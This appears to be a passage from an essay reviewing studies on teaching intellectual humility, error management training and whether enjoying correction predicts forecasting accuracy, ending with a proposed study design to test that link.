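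These studies had no comparison group, so the rise may come from answering the same questions twice. In the chatbot trial, people who had talked about pets or firefighters gained 0.07 points, about 1.2% of the scale's range. The Italians gained 1.1%. Ruzzante and colleagues gave the two questionnaires in the Italian study two weeks apart, but they gave the knowledge test just before the second one, so the results do not show that any effect lasts. They also did not check whether people's judgements became more accurate.

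Longer courses may teach more. Haran and colleagues describe two from the 1980s that improved students' thinking skills. One gave students eight months of decision-making exercises with feedback, and the other taught them to look for arguments on both sides of a question. Haran and colleagues proposed using tasks like their own to test whether such courses also improve people's estimates and forecasts.

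### Learning by making errors

Error management training, which uses encouraging slogans about mistakes, has better evidence than humility lessons because researchers measured what people could do afterwards. Keith and Frese found an average advantage of 0.44 standard deviations, but this advantage depends on several conditions.

The measured benefit depends partly on when researchers test performance. Learners who explore on their own make mistakes and sometimes settle for poor solutions, so Keith and Frese did not expect them to do better during the training itself. On tasks after the training, their average advantage was 0.56. Results during the training could easily make the method look ineffective.

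The advantage was largest on unfamiliar tasks, which favours using the method in research, where problems rarely repeat.

Keith and Frese also argue that learners must be able to see their errors, since the trainer does not point them out. A person learning a drawing program notices at once that she has moved an object instead of enlarging it. But a researcher with a mistaken theory may get no such signal for years, so the training can do little for her until she has a test that her theory could fail.

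One of the slogans is "You have made an error? Great! Because now you can learn something new!" *Integrating Errors into the Training Process* (Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues, 2003) describes the instructions as rules of thumb for reducing the negative emotional effects of errors. They were not meant to make errors pleasant, although the slogan sounds like advice to enjoy them. In the experiment, 87 people learned a computer program, and those who received the instructions did better than those who explored without them.

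*Self-Regulation in Error Management Training* explains why the wording may help. Suppressing a bad feeling after an error uses up attention the learner needs for the task, but reinterpreting the error before the feeling develops does not. In that experiment, students who trained with errors outperformed those who followed step-by-step instructions by 0.75 standard deviations on unfamiliar tasks.

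### Enjoyment is a different trait

None of the 13 statements in the two questionnaires mentions how correction feels. A person could get full marks on both while dreading every refutation, as long as she thinks she should accept it and believes that she does. Someone else could enjoy the surprise of being wrong but then forget to change her opinion.

Need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys hard thinking, is the closest these studies come to measuring enjoyment. It did not predict accuracy in any of Haran and colleagues' experiments, though they cite an earlier study that found a positive link with accuracy in judgement. But someone who enjoys hard thinking may still hate to see their own theory refuted.

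Mellers and colleagues suggest that intelligent and knowledgeable forecasters may have enjoyed the tournament more, and that this enjoyment may have kept them engaged. They did not measure enjoyment, and enjoying a forecasting contest is different from being glad to learn that a forecast was wrong.

None of these studies measured whether people who enjoy being corrected are more accurate, and nobody appears to have tested it directly. The experiments on embracing discomfort measured motivation, not accuracy. The tournament measured forecasters' accuracy but not how they felt about their errors.

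A simple survey could not show that enjoying correction makes people more accurate, because accuracy could cause the enjoyment. A good forecaster learns that she was slightly wrong, often on questions where she is doing well overall, while a poor one repeatedly learns that she was badly wrong. The good forecaster would find correction easier to enjoy even if her attitude had contributed nothing to her skill.

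Researchers could reduce this problem by asking newcomers how they feel about correction before they receive any scores, then comparing the answers with the newcomers' accuracy over the following season. If the correlation were as small as the one for open-mindedness, they would need about 780 forecasters to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To find out whether learning to enjoy correction improves accuracy, they would have to train a random half of the forecasters to enjoy it and give the other half equally long training on something else.
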